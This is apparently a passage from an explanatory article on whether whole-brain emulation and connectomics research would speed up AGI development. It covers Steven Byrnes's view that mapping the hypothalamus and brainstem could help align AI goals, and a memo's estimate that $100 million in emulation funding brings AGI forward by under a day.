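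Emulation projects might use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. Training a network to be useful is easier than making it learn exactly as a human does, so the result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then become steadily stranger as its non-human way of learning took over. It would be a poor emulation but possibly a good start for a new kind of AI. One neuroscientist at Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

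A project could try to keep all its partial results secret until it had a complete emulation, but according to the post, a project that large and long could not plausibly prevent leaks. If that is right, a leading emulation project might lose its advantage to an AI company before any rival had copied its emulation. Projects that feared this would have a reason to keep their research secret, although Eckersley and Sandberg advise sharing it openly.

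Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, mostly agrees about projects that aim for a complete emulation, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn, such as the cortex, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain the circuits for innate drives. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what a person has already learned and reveals little about how the cortex learns, which is what AI developers would most like to know. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem could help researchers find out what makes people care about one another, and perhaps build something similar into AI. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne also want maps of these deep structures to guide the design of AI's goals.

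In a comment on the 2026 post, Byrnes estimated that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these few thousand groups of neurons a year. At that rate the work would take centuries, so he wants connectomics to speed it up. The post's author replied that its argument was mainly about projects aiming for full emulation, and was unsure whether connectomics alone would help AI developers.

Byrnes and the post's author both think that emulation requires understanding the brain well, whereas Koene and Sandberg thought a project might reproduce what neurons do without that understanding. Byrnes compares emulation without it to simulating every transistor in the 1972 video game *Pong*, which he says the fastest modern computers can't do in real time. If he is right, AI developers will probably be able to build brain-like AI before anyone can emulate a person. He thinks the two could arrive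 at nearly the same time if complete human connectomes already existed. A very secretive and lucky project might then have emulation a few years before brain-like AI existed, which would make something close to Shulman's scenario possible again.

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. It attributes about 3 per cent of AI progress to neuroscience and estimates that $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant research. Multiplying these two rough figures gives 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days.

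This estimate is reassuring about small grants, but at the same rate a $10 billion emulation project would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks. The memo also makes a generous allowance for the chance that AI progress stalls and one discovery about the brain restarts it, which would raise the figure to more than eight months. If the forecasts are right, though, most of the $10 billion will be spent after AGI has arrived, too late to bring it forward.
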